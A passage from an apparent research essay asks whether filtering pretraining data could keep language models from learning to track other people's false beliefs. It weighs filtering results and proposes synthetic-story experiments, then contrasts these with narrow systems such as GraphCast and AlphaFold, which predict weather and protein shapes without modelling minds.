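O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Filtering has been less successful against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Belief attribution doesn't clearly belong to either group, but it isn't confined to a small share of documents. Readers of news, novels, emails and instructions all have to follow what people know and want. Even a physics paper may explain why earlier researchers were mistaken.

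Removing words such as "thinks" and "believes" wouldn't be enough. In the story about David's wine, a model has to take into account what David missed to predict the word "garage." Nothing marks that word as being about minds, so a filter would have to track David's belief to remove it. A removable part might absorb some of these unlabeled cases, as it did with Spanish. But a sentence about David's mistake doesn't stand out from other sentences about wine the way Spanish stands out from English.

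It is hard to say how many such cases a filter could miss and still work. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a false belief. Without a filter, a model trained on 5 trillion tokens would see 5 billion of them, and a filter that caught 99% would leave 50 million. On the same assumption, the Pythia models that Rivière and colleagues tested saw about 300 million and still answered false-belief questions at chance. A good filter might therefore prevent a model of that size from learning to track false beliefs. Larger models learn more from each example, though, so the same filter could fail on them.

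Filtering could also damage abilities that developers want to keep. When Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled units that respond to stories about minds, models also got worse at understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words. A model that never learned to consider what people have in mind might misread ordinary requests. If someone says "the report is too long," it might agree without offering to shorten the report.

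Keeping the ability out after training might be harder still. The filtered biology models could use the missing information when a passage supplied it. A passage could explain false beliefs just by saying that people act on what they last saw or heard, even if things have since changed. A capable reasoner could apply that rule immediately. Conversations with users and post-training on human preferences would also provide evidence about minds, whereas ordinary use rarely teaches a model how to make a pathogen.

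No published training run appears to have removed language about mental states or other social content to see what a model would fail to learn. Hu and colleagues suggest a related experiment that would test which kinds of training text improve theory of mind. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) asks what a model would be like if its data contained nothing about subjective experience, and proposes investigating this with WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia. Wikipedia may contain fewer first-person descriptions of feelings than other text, but its many biographies and articles about wars and scientific disputes still provide plenty of evidence about what people believed and how they acted.

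Researchers could start with a smaller test, using simple synthetic stories like those in the Spanish experiment. One set of stories would include people, objects and even the word "thinks," but every character would see everything that happened, so no one would hold a false belief. A second set would be the same except that characters sometimes missed an event. Suppose models trained on the two sets were equally good at tracking objects and outdated photographs, but only the second could predict what mistaken characters would do. That would be good evidence that a model can learn about the world without learning about false beliefs. The researchers could then count how many new examples the first model needed to catch up.

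### Models of weather and proteins

Some very capable AI systems learn from data that contain almost no information about minds. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned to predict the weather from about 40 years of records of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. It forecasts up to ten days ahead, and in 2023 it outperformed the leading conventional system on most measures. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from known protein structures and the sequences of related proteins.

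These systems show that it is possible to accurately predict a complicated part of the world without modeling minds, since the path of a storm and the shape of a protein don't depend on what anyone believes. In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah used AlphaFold as an example of how AI can already do superhuman scientific work without modeling people.

Even these data contain some information about people. Scientists have determined the structures of some proteins because they matter for medicine, and of others because they are easy to study. A model could in principle learn something about researchers' interests from which proteins are included. But that is far less than it would need to predict what a particular researcher will do after missing a meeting.

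GraphCast works without attributing beliefs to anyone because weather forecasting doesn't require it. Its success therefore doesn't show that a system that needs this ability could lose it without getting worse at other things. Yudkowsky, Garrabrant and Hubinger had in mind a system that could solve new problems across science and engineering, and many of those problems involve people. For example, a forecast of how many people will leave the coast before a hurricane has to account for whether they believe the warning.

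Self-play has produced superhuman Go players without training on human games. Garrabrant suggested extending methods like this to mathematics, and perhaps physics, to get closer to a general system. A system trained this way could learn to reason without reading anything a person had written. It might still learn about agents in general, because planning can involve thinking about what another planner would do, and Garrabrant was unsure whether a powerful system could avoid this.

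Narrow models also rely on their users to understand people. A biologist decides which protein matters to patients, and a forecaster decides how to word a warning so that the public takes it seriously. If a general AI agent takes over those decisions and uses AlphaFold or GraphCast as a tool, the agent will need to understand people even though the tool doesn't.
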